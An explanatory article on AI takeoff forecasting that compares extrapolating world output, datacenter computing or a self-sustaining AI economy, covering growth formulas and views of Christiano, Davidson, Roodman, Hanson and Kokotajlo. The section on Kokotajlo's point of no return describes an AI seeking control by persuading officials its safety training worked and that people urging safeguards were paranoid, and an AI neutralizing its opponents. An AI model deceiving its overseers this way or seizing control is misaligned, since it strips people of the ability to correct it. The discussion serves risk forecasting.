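# Choosing which economy to extrapolate when forecasting AI takeoff: the human economy, datacenter capacity or a separate AI economy

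## What an AI takeoff forecast extrapolates

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Forecasters mostly disagree about whether this would take decades, a few years or much less. No takeoff has happened yet, so they have to extrapolate from something that is already growing or might start to grow. The candidates grow at very different rates. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power of the chips that companies buy for AI more than doubles each year. An economy of AIs and robots that built more AIs and robots, if one came to exist, might grow faster than both. Much of the forecast therefore depends on which of these the forecaster chooses.

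The word "takeoff" has no single precise definition. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for whether this has happened are generally ambiguous. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they take decades or centuries, moderate if they take months or years, and fast if they take minutes to days. Those categories don't specify when a takeoff starts or ends. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that does, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead measures the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks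 (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. Christiano's test relies on economic statistics, while Davidson's measure requires a judgment of what AI could do, so the two can give different speeds for the same history.

### Growth rates and doubling times

World output here means gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year. Counting only final goods avoids counting the steel in a car twice, once as steel and again as part of the car. Forecasters normally mean real GWP, which is adjusted for inflation.

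A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If something grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Three rates cover most of the debate:

- At 3% a year, ln 1.03 is about 0.0296, and the doubling time is about 23 years.
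- At 30% a year, ln 1.3 is about 0.262, and the doubling time is about 2.6 years.
- At 100% a year, ln 2 divided by ln 2 is 1, so the doubling time is one year.

Reversing the formula gives the annual growth rate from a doubling time. Something that doubles every nine months multiplies by 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, in a year, which is growth of 150%, not 250%. This mistake is easy to make when some sources write "2.5×" and others write percentages.

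### Drawing a boundary around a system

Every growth rate describes a system, meaning the people, machines and resources whose growth the forecaster measures. Drawing a boundary around a system means listing what is inside it, what enters as input and what leaves as output.

Suppose a chain of bakeries doubles its number of shops every year. The shops, ovens and bakers are inside the boundary. Flour, electricity, new recruits and customers' money come in, and bread goes out. While the chain is small, it uses so little of the country's flour that the doubling can continue. Once it buys a fifth of the flour, two more doublings take it to four fifths, and a third is impossible unless the harvest has grown or the bakers have learned to get more bread from the same flour. From then on, the chain grows about as fast as its flour supply. Its record of yearly doublings was accurate, but it could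 be safely extrapolated only while the inputs kept pace.

AI hardware also depends on electricity and money from outside the sector. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, because each year builders used about 1.6 times as many chips and each chip performed about 1.6 times as well. Over the same period, the power these machines need doubled every year and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Extending the nine-month doubling for another decade on the same pattern therefore assumes ten more doublings of power, a roughly thousandfold increase.

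Part of an economy can also grow faster than the whole economy that supplies it, but only for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's was growing about fourfold a year. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the stock rises by a third each year. Suppose a company starts with a tenth of the world's stock and both rates hold. After about eight years it would have the entire stock, and its computing power could no longer grow fourfold a year.

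### The three candidate systems

The widest system that forecasters use is the whole human economy, measured by gross world product (GWP). It includes nearly everything that production depends on, such as workers, factories, laboratories and chip plants. The inputs from outside are mostly sunlight and materials dug out of the ground. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). That forecast already includes the effect of strong investment in AI infrastructure, which the IMF credited for most of the slight improvement in its outlook.

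Datacenter capacity is a much narrower system, consisting of the stock of computing available to AI. Forecasters measure it in power, chips, operations per second or money. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The system takes in chips, electricity, construction workers and investors' money from outside, and its output is the work that AI systems do. A forecaster who extrapolates this system must still estimate how much each doubling of computing changes the world.

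The third candidate is an AI economy, made up of AI systems and the chips, robots, factories, mines and power plants that produce more of them. AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra described how one might come about in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025. In her account, AIs that beat the best human experts at any remote computer job would first use human physical labor to build robots. Within perhaps a year or a couple of years, machines controlled by the AIs would run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials, and human labor would no longer be an input. Because this economy does not yet exist, it has no past growth to extrapolate, so any growth rate has to come from an estimate of how fast its parts could reproduce.

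Datacenters are part of the human economy, and an AI economy would start out inside it too. A LessWrong post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows why this matters with an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at 1 (both made-up values), the yearly totals are 101, 103, 109, 127, 181 and 343. Total growth rises from 2% in the first year to about 90% in the fifth, although neither part's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who extrapolated the total from its first-year growth would badly underestimate later output. Extrapolating the AI part separately would give the right answer, but only because the example assumes that AI needs nothing from the human part and never runs short of anything else.

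### Growth that speeds up

Growth at a steady 3% and growth at a steady tripling are both exponential: the rate stays the same, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In super-exponential growth the rate itself rises, and the doublings get shorter. A compact way to write both is

dY/dt = k · Y^c

where Y is output, dY/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. With c equal to 1 this is ordinary exponential growth. With c above 1, a bigger economy has a higher growth rate. If c is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a doubling that takes 16 years leads to doublings of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on. The endless series adds up to 32 years, at which point the equation has output going to infinity. No real economy could do that. The sensible reading is that growth keeps speeding up until it meets a limit that the equation leaves out.

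Human history arguably once followed such a curve. More people try out more ideas, some of those ideas make food production more efficient, and more food supports more people. Cotra estimates that the most advanced economies grew maybe 0.1% a year around 3000 BC, which would double them in almost 700 years, and that they now grow about 2% a year, which doubles them in 35. The ancient figures are rough, and she says that people who expect slower change tend to find the long-run data too unreliable to use. Both sides agree that growth accelerated during the Industrial Revolution.

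The loop weakened around 1900, when rising wealth stopped bringing faster population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could restore it. They call an input "accumulable" if investing output can produce more of it. Machines are accumulable, and AI workers would be too, but human workers mostly are not, because a richer country cannot simply buy a larger population.

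In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is Y = A · K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is capital, which now includes the AIs doing the work, and β is how strongly output responds to more capital. The ratio λ/φ is how strongly technology responds to more research spending, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling capital multiplies output by 2^β, and doubling research spending eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ). So if β and λ/φ add up to more than 1, doubling both inputs eventually more than doubles output. The larger output funds still more of both, and growth is super-exponential. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so any β above 0.68 is enough for super-exponential growth.

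That is not a demanding condition, which makes this one of the stronger arguments for very fast growth. But the argument assumes AI that can replace human labor across the economy, and the authors warn that they are applying growth models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### The outside view, and the range of forecasts

Many forecasters distrust this sort of model and prefer to take an outside view, forecasting from how similar past cases went rather than from the details of the present one. For example, a family planning a new kitchen can add up the days each job should take, or it can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took, which will include delays that nobody would have thought to list.

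The difficulty is choosing the reference class. Growth in the leading economies stayed near 2% over the last 150 years, even as electricity, television, computers and the internet arrived, and it will probably stay there if AI is comparable to those technologies. But AI may instead belong with the large changes of the last 10,000 years, including the Industrial Revolution, and over that period growth sped up. Both are outside views, and Cotra thinks the two camps mostly rely on different ones.

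Wiblin described a wide range of forecasts for AI's effect on economic growth, all from thoughtful people who have studied the question. At the low end, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which he estimated was about a 15% increase on the current rate. At the high end, growth peaks at 1,000% a year or more. He called this a 100-, 1,000- or 10,000-fold disagreement.

Published estimates fall in between. Davidson's 2021 report defined explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year, and tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. They review a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines do most jobs. Computing was improving at roughly that rate, so growth in his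 model in effect moves from the rate of the human economy to the rate of improvement in computing.

| Rate | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading economies today | 2% | 35 years |
| Low end of Wiblin's range | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Hanson's economy run by machines | 40% | 2.1 years |
| High end of Wiblin's range, at peak | 1,000% | 3.5 months |

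Some of the gap between economists' and AI futurists' forecasts may come from how growth is measured. A commenter on Wiblin's Effective Altruism Forum post of the interview pointed out that statisticians calculate real growth from market transactions, adjusted for price changes. There is vastly more AI-generated video now than ten years ago, but it costs so little that it adds almost nothing to measured output. The commenter suspected that the two groups would disagree less if the futurists forecast physical output or energy use instead. That is probably right, but forecasters at the low end also expect little physical change. Cotra describes the mainstream picture of 2050 as a slightly larger population with somewhat better medicine and slightly longer lives.

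## Deciding which event the forecast is about

A forecaster has to decide which event to forecast before choosing a system to extrapolate, because each event depends on a different system. AI could take over most AI research inside a few datacenters while farms, hospitals and building sites carried on as before. It could also put millions of office workers out of a job without being able to run a chip factory. Growth in datacenter capacity is a good guide to when AI could do research, but not to when employers will dismiss their accountants.

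Davidson draws a related distinction in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. Deployment decisions and bottlenecks slow impact much more than capabilities. He thinks capabilities takeoff could last less than a year even if progress is smooth. Most companies would probably need longer than that to reorganize around the resulting AI.

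### World output as the yardstick

Christiano's 2018 test measures impact by whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, so a single burst of growth can't count as both. According to AI Impacts, he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that growth runs at 10%, 15%, 22% and 33% in four successive years and then reaches 100%. Output more than doubles over the first four years, to about 2.05 times its starting level, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3% until the year it reaches 100%, output rises only about 13% over the four years before, and the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff requires average growth of about 19% a year for four years, which is about six times the current rate.

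Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast under Christiano's test can depend on a modest difference in how fast AI output grows, so applying the test requires a growth rate for AI itself. In the example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI output triples every year, and total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, which together with ordinary human growth more than doubled the total, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about half of human output. The total has grown by only about two thirds over the previous four years, even with 3% annual growth in the human part, so the takeoff is fast.

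Output was still a practical measure because it puts software, medicine and steel on one scale, and statisticians already publish it. Christiano defended the test in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who expects a much more sudden change. Christiano said his only general way to judge whether an advance mattered to people was whether it was worth a lot of money (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

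He also expected economic output to rise along with AI's other effects, including military power. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that brings almost as much growth and military strength. Investors would have a strong incentive to fund the earlier system. Anyone able to fund an AI that could take over the world could have profited by spending half as much six months earlier on one that transformed the economy.

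History gives this some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found two in one long-run dataset, both around the agricultural revolution. These exceptions may not be real, because the ancient figures are mostly based on population estimates and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. Christiano has put the chance of a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling first at about 30%.

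### A point of no return before or after growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that the test measured the wrong event. He thought people who want to reduce AI risk should forecast the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. He expected this to be an extended period rather than a single day, and it could come years before any AI visibly takes control.

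Kokotajlo's main argument is that faster GWP growth and a point of no return would both follow from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different capabilities and after different delays. Growth would be a good guide to the point of no return only if both the capabilities and the delays happened to match. He compares using GWP to forecast AI with using global temperature to forecast fossil fuel consumption, which reverses cause and effect.

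He gives several reasons why humans might lose control before growth picks up:

- New AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating millions of jobs requires AI that costs less than the workers, but a political faction might happily pay a million dollars a day for one very clever adviser.
- Speeding up the world economy means designing new products and robots, testing them and building factories. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
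- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- An AI seeking control might not need an army at the start. It might only need to convince officials that its safety training had worked and that the people calling for more safeguards were paranoid.

None of this shows that humans would lose control before growth accelerated, and Kokotajlo didn't claim that it did. He accepted that the point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it, and concluded that GWP was a noisy guide either way. In a later review of his post, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first and that most AI risk lies in scenarios where it does.

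*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses European colonialism as its historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in gross world product only picked up around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The UK's population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% a year from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by ancient standards, because 6,000 years of growth at that rate would have multiplied the population by about 4,000.

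The commenter's modern equivalent was US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with things getting clearly crazy during the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. It still gives his view some support, because Europeans did much of their conquering while population growth was below half a percent a year, and few people at the time could have recognized that as an acceleration.

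Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by what the world is like leading up to the point of no return. By his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller AI failures give warning, the AIs differ from one another, people are widely alarmed, many projects share the progress, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are much harder to measure than a growth rate, as he admits, but they bear directly on whether anyone could still act.

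A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test even if people have little time to respond. In one scenario, a government requisitions the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, so the point of no return soon passes. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so GWP doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

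Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected GWP to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy an AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI can be put to work across the economy before its successor is ready. If deployment takes longer than that, growth statistics may never show the effects of the last AI that people could safely have learned from.

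### Normal growth until a sudden end

Yudkowsky took this possibility to its extreme. In the 2021 debate he said that he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of explosive growth that humans would see. (Christiano put actual growth at 3–4%, but nothing in the argument depends on the exact rate.)

One of his reasons was regulation. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. The company that ended the world might have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years from approving the car.

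He also thought that small improvements in AI could cross a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies away if the multiplication factor is 0.999, but grows exponentially in an almost identical reactor where the factor is 1.001. Likewise, an AI just short of being able to improve itself might have little economic effect, while a slightly better one might improve without stopping.

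Christiano replied that before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would have been able to do it in a month, years before, and would have taken off first. He thought AI could do a lot to improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that every country refusing to build them was unlikely. He expected AI revenues to probably be in the trillions of dollars by the time companies were spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research.

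Christiano predicted that gross world product would very likely grow 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, but said that his own view didn't forbid it. They also noticed that Yudkowsky could never collect on such a bet, since he would win only when the world ended. Rapid AI-driven growth would therefore be evidence for Christiano, but normal growth fits both views until very late.

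### AI revenue as an earlier signal

AI revenue should start to rise well before world output does, and a 2023 proposal uses it to compare the two views. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast-takeoff view, they will earn less by then, perhaps anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a range of six orders of magnitude.

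Someone who believes in fast takeoff might think the highest revenue AI reaches before takeoff is equally likely to fall in each of the six steps. Revenue of $1 billion, roughly the proposal's estimate for 2023, rules out two of them. That person would have given AI a two-thirds chance of reaching this revenue before takeoff, while someone who believes in slow takeoff would have given it a probability of nearly 1, so reaching it multiplies the odds of slow takeoff by 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion rules out four steps and multiplies the original odds by 3. Someone who began at even odds would then give slow takeoff a probability of 75%.

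The calculation depends on that even spread, but a critic objected that people who believe in fast takeoff don't have to assume it. Conservation of energy can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays, so tritium's half-life is no evidence against it. Similarly, someone can expect a sudden takeoff from a future kind of AI while also expecting today's kind to earn as much as the internet industry. On this view, early revenue was never in doubt, because the language translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and even poor machine translation could take some of that.

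The critic is right about the early steps, but a believer in fast takeoff must still expect revenue to level off at some point. Otherwise, AI would transform the economy before the sudden takeoff. How well revenue tests this view depends on the ceiling the believer names in advance. Revenue can also mislead because a company that uses its own AI internally may record no sale, so spending on AI is probably a steadier measure.

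### Years of progress in physical technology

Cotra prefers a measure closer to what AI could physically do. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), she starts from the average pace of progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. Takeoff speed is how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace the fields then make in each calendar year.

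She sketches three curves on this scale:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to an unfathomably superhuman level within months. Physical technology barely changes during that time. Then, in months, weeks or days, the AI creates technologies that would have taken humans centuries.
- **Slow takeoff.** AI still accelerates its own improvement, but only as machines take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. Physical technology speeds up noticeably before AI can do all of science, and the world becomes unrecognizable within a few years.
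- **No takeoff.** Automated science makes research modestly faster, or only makes up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

Cotra fixes the date at 2028 to make the curves comparable, although she thinks a slower takeoff would probably start later. She suspects that many people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon but worry little about it have the no-takeoff curve in mind.

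Measuring progress in years of technological advance per calendar year makes it easier to see why speed matters. If technology advances 400 years per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI could be 200 years ahead in weapons. At two years per calendar year, the same lead is worth one year. (Both rates are illustrative.) Unlike Christiano's test, this measure doesn't depend on consumers buying anything. But no agency publishes it, and people would have to agree on how to average progress in different technologies, such as batteries and spacecraft. Cotra still considers GWP an important yardstick, but thinks it adds complications that her argument doesn't need.

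Inventing a technology is also different from building it in quantity. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses Cotra's prediction that an AI civilization would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two and calls for more thought about what such projects would physically require.

### The system behind each event

For each event, it is usually most useful to extrapolate the system that would delay it longest. Automated AI research mainly needs computing power and better software, and two existing methods forecast these without forecasting gross world product (GWP). *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a long line of forecasts that estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and predict when that much will be available. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from automated research,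 estimates how long humans alone would need for each further software advance, and shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work.

Physical work has different limits because robots can't be copied like software. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, therefore estimate robot production from past manufacturing, factory construction times and the supply of components. These limits matter most for self-sufficient AI, meaning an AI population that could maintain and expand itself without humans. They matter for a takeover only if it requires physical force, and Kokotajlo's scenarios of persuasion and political influence mostly don't.

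| Event | System that best predicts it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Human economy | Employers, customers and regulators decide how quickly AI replaces workers, although datacenter capacity limits how many it can replace. |
| Explosive GWP growth | AI economy | The human workforce can't grow 30% a year, so AIs and machines that produce more of themselves would have to supply most of the extra output. |
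| Automated AI research | Datacenter capacity | The work needs chips, electricity and better software, but few robots. |
| AI able to overpower states | Datacenter capacity if persuasion or hacking is enough; AI economy if it takes physical force | A few expensive AIs might gain political control, but fighting a war would take weapons, robots and factories. |
| Human labor no longer needed | AI economy | Machines would have to do all the mining, building and repair, including the work of replacing themselves. |

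## Extrapolating the whole human economy

Gross world product (GWP) has the longest record of any quantity a takeoff forecaster might extrapolate, and the forecast depends on how much of that record the forecaster uses. Growth in the richest countries has barely changed for 150 years, and extending that trend gives a forecast of about 2% growth per person a year. World growth has sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years, which leads to a forecast that the growth rate will rise without limit. Robin Hanson looks back further still and sees a few long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps, a pattern that leads to a forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks.

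### The last 150 years

US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Economists usually treat the US as the frontier, meaning the place with the most productive technology. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by copying existing methods. World output grows somewhat faster than 2% because the population is rising and some poorer countries are catching up. If the frontier rate lasts until 2100, output per person there will be a little over four times what it is now.

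Davidson calls this the standard story in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The experts in the best survey he could find agreed with it. Their average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention advanced AI, so it's weak evidence that they had considered explosive growth and rejected it.

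Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers all arrived during this period, and it's hard to find any of them on a chart of US growth. The economist Matt Clancy offers an explanation in Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate about AI and growth. He borrows a model from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventing new technology takes a huge number of different tasks, and none of them can be skipped. Each year, two things happen:

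- Innovation gets harder, so every task needs 1% more hours of work to keep technology advancing at the same pace.
- Machines take over 1% of the tasks. The people who used to do them retrain, which gives each remaining task about 1% more workers.

The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, a steady supply of new technology keeps growth from falling. Growth rises only if automation speeds up or if machines eventually do everything.

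Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%. The pace of progress then rises by about 4% a year. Growth would go from 2% to 4% in 17 years and reach 20% after about 56 years, when people would be doing only about 6% of the original tasks. So even a fivefold increase in the speed of automation produces a fairly slow acceleration in this model.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and companies had to reorganize around every one. AI that could do anything a person can might automate many tasks at once. More investment also buys more computing power, but not many more engineers. Clancy accepted that such a break could happen, but pointed out that for a century rising wages have given companies a reason to automate the remaining human jobs, and growth hasn't picked up. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks,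 Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of growth at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

Growth could also fall below 2%. In semi-endogenous growth models, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. That fits the last 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially but growth per person held constant. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a lot this century, which would eventually slow the growth in researchers too. Davidson gives these models about a 75% chance of being the right explanation of recent growth, so he expects growth to decline without major progress in AI.

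### The last 10,000 years

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, chart US output per person since 1820, which rises at a nearly constant rate, and world output per person since 1500, which accelerates as one country after another industrializes. They warn that neither chart is a reliable guide to the exact path of future growth. According to Davidson, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extrapolating that pattern would give growth of 30% a year within a few decades.

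The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Growth accelerates because people can share ideas. A thousand farms can use the same plough design at once, but not the same plough or ox.

Doubling the number of farmers, fields and tools would double output even if nobody learned anything new, because people could copy every existing farm. But twice as many people also produce more ideas, which make both the old and the new farms more productive, so output more than doubles. (If good land runs out the gain is smaller, though usually still enough for growth to accelerate.)

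The economist Michael Kremer found some support for this in 1993. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another, and ranked them by population in 10,000 BCE and by level of technology in 1500. The two rankings were identical. That would happen by chance only one time in 120, although something other than population might explain the match.

### How accelerating growth reaches infinity

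The loop implies that a bigger economy has a higher growth rate. The equation for super-exponential growth expresses this if the exponent is written as 1 + b:

dY/dt = k · Y^(1+b)

Y is output and b measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

g = k · Y^b

If b is 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. To find how long output takes to reach infinity, rearrange the equation so that it gives the time needed for each small increase in output:

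dt = dY / (k · Y^(1+b))

Adding up these times from today's output, Y₀, to infinity gives a finite total, because each further increase takes less and less time:

time left = 1 / (b · k · Y₀^b) = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

With growth of 3% and b = 0.5, the time left is 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. When growth reaches 6%, 33 years remain, and when it reaches 30%, fewer than seven. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end. The result is also very sensitive to b. At 3% growth, halving b to 0.25 doubles the time left to 133 years.

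In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The curve reaches infinity in 2047. In 1990 dollars, it passes $500 trillion ten years before that and about $31 quadrillion one year before. Output thus grows about 60-fold as the time left shrinks to a tenth, which corresponds to a b of about 0.56.

A smooth curve leaves out events like the Black Death, so Roodman built a version in which growth also varies at random. He expected this might make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But when he projected the fitted equation forward from output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69. That probability accounts for the randomness of history and the difficulty of estimating the equation's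 parameters, but it assumes that the equation itself is correct.

Nobody expects the infinite output that Roodman's model projects for 2047. Roodman concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and could end in an explosion, a collapse or some mixture of the two. Forecasters can more sensibly use the model to estimate when growth will first exceed 30% a year. Davidson reports that the model gives 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

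### Where the accelerating curve fails

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then comparing its prediction with the next figure. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that started from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also far above the model's predictions, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. If the model were right, high and low results should be scattered through history. Three high results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution broke from the earlier growth curve.

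The recent shortfall matters more for a forecast. An economy that is 28 years from infinity with b at 0.5 should be growing at about 7% a year, but the world economy grew at roughly half that rate in 2019. Davidson built an alternative that keeps the historical pattern of acceleration but starts from the average growth rate of the previous 20 years. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years. The formula above gives a similar delay. At the actual growth rate, it puts infinity 67 years after 2019, in 2086 rather than 2047. Davidson gives his version more weight than Roodman's, which seems right because a forecast should at least begin from the current growth rate.

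The ancient figures are also very rough, since they are mostly estimates of population. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the estimated cost of subsistence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures historians often use, admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical but added, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Davidson's checks suggested that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, but a longer analysis by Ben Garfinkel disagreed.

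But the main reason not to extend the curve is that the feedback loop behind it broke. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. More output now produced richer and better educated people instead of more people. The theory predicts that growth should stop accelerating without a growing population to turn output into more ideas, and growth did stop accelerating around 1900.

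A similar forecast had already failed for population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

Davidson considered whether growth stopped accelerating for another reason, such as ideas suddenly becoming much harder to find, and thought this was less likely. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as quickly as they did. In the same models, growth would have stopped accelerating after the demographic transition even if ideas had stayed much easier to find.

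In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman says present conditions make it reasonable to expect world economic growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth will probably slow or stop by 2100 and countries that are catching up will have less left to copy. He tests that expectation against the long historical record.

### Hanson's growth modes

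Hanson proposed a different shape in 2000. He was the first to study economic output, as opposed to population, over such a long period, according to Roodman, and he took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long. Instead of one accelerating curve, Hanson fitted a sequence of growth modes. Within each mode the economy grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time, until a faster mode takes over. Bostrom gives the fitted doubling times in *Superintelligence*:

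| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster |
| Next mode, if the pattern repeats | 9 to 16 days | 140 to 250 times faster |

Bostrom rounds the prediction to a doubling about every two weeks. Hanson also noted that each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next began, and took this as weak evidence that another might arrive within about a century.

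Hanson's model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, which requires growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never sustained that rate, but the model treats today's economy as a mixture of farming and industry that hasn't yet reached the full industrial rate. If the industrial mode is instead the world's current 3% growth, which doubles the economy every 23 years, it is only about 40 times faster than farming. Another 40-fold jump would cut the doubling time to about seven months, which is more than ten times as long as the predicted two weeks.

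Two jumps are also very few to extrapolate from, and the evidence for the earlier one comes from the period with the worst data. Nothing in the fitted doubling times explains what would start another mode. (In his 2001 model, Hanson proposed machine intelligence as one possible cause.)

Still, the idea of sudden jumps has support. Most economic papers on very long-run growth describe a structural change in the economy around the Industrial Revolution, as Davidson acknowledges, and the run of high results in Roodman's test fits that description better than it fits a smooth curve. Someone who prefers this reading can't rule out explosive growth just by pointing to the last 150 years. They would also have to explain why earlier jumps happened and why there won't be another. The modes are a reason to take a large jump seriously, but they aren't a good way to predict its size or date.

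### Whether AI could restore the loop

AI could restore the loop by standing in for a growing population. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a human. Companies could then use their profits to build more workers.

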